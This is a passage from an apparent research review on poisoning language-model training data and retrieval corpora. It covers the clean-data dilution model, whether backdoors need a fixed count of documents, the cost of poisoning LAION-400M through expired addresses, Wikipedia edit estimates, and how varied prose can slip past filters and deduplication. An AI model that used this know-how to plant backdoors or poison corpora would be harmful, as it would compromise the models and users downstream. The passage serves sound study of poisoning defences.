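Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model that shows when clean data dilutes poison. In this model, each example affects just one of many separate parameters. If every parameter has plenty of clean examples, poison at rate ε moves each parameter by an amount proportional to ε, so the squared error is proportional to ε². If each parameter has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example moves its parameter a long way. The error then grows with the share of parameters hit, which is proportional to ε.

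A trigger that never occurs in clean text is like a parameter with no clean examples. This is only an analogy, since Halder and colleagues did not study triggers, but it may explain why the same clean data can protect general quality while leaving a backdoor intact.

In retrieval, the rate is the right measure for an attacker who wants to falsify a fixed share of all the answers in a corpus.

### Are larger datasets easier to poison?

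Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up. They reason that the "attack surface for injecting malicious content expands proportionally" with the dataset while the attacker's needs stay nearly constant. Their experiments support only the claim about the attacker's needs, because they put the poison into the training data themselves and didn't measure how much an outsider could get in. A constant count makes a large dataset easier to poison than people had assumed, but not necessarily easier than a small one.

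Suppose 250 documents are enough to poison a model, and each document the attacker publishes has probability *p* of ending up in the training set. The attacker then has to publish about 250/*p* documents. If a developer who used to collect 2% of suitable web pages now collects 20%, that number falls from 12,500 to 1,250. If the developer instead enlarges the dataset with licensed books or text it generates itself, *p* stays the same, and the attacker has to publish as many documents as before.

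The premise that a larger dataset gives attackers more chances to insert material is most plausible for data from the open web, where a larger crawl takes in more pages that outsiders can edit. In their review of security threats, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of web addresses for some 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. That share is about 40,000 images. The attacker changes what an address serves after the dataset's makers have listed it, and a longer list probably contains more addresses that an attacker can take over. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

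The premise can fail because developers filter pages for quality, remove duplicates and favour trusted sources, and stricter selection can lower *p* even while the dataset grows. Growth may also come from sources the attacker can't reach. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. If Dolma's makers doubled its size by adding text from other sources, that share would halve, but the attacker could still alter the same amount of Wikipedia.

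These defences have to work very well against an attack that needs so few documents. If 25,000 poisoned documents would otherwise get in, a filter must remove more than 99% of them to leave fewer than 250. Deduplication removes copies, but the attacker can write documents that differ. Hu and colleagues warn that poison in ordinary prose gives filters little to detect. They didn't test this, because they added their documents to an already prepared web dataset.

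None of these studies measured *p* for datasets of different sizes, so the claim that larger training sets are easier to poison is still a conjecture.

The same reasoning applies to a retrieval corpus, except that growth can also raise the entry threshold. An attacker's chances to insert a passage depend mainly on who is allowed to add text. If a company lets its assistant search public comments as well as its own help pages, the corpus could become much easier to poison while barely growing.
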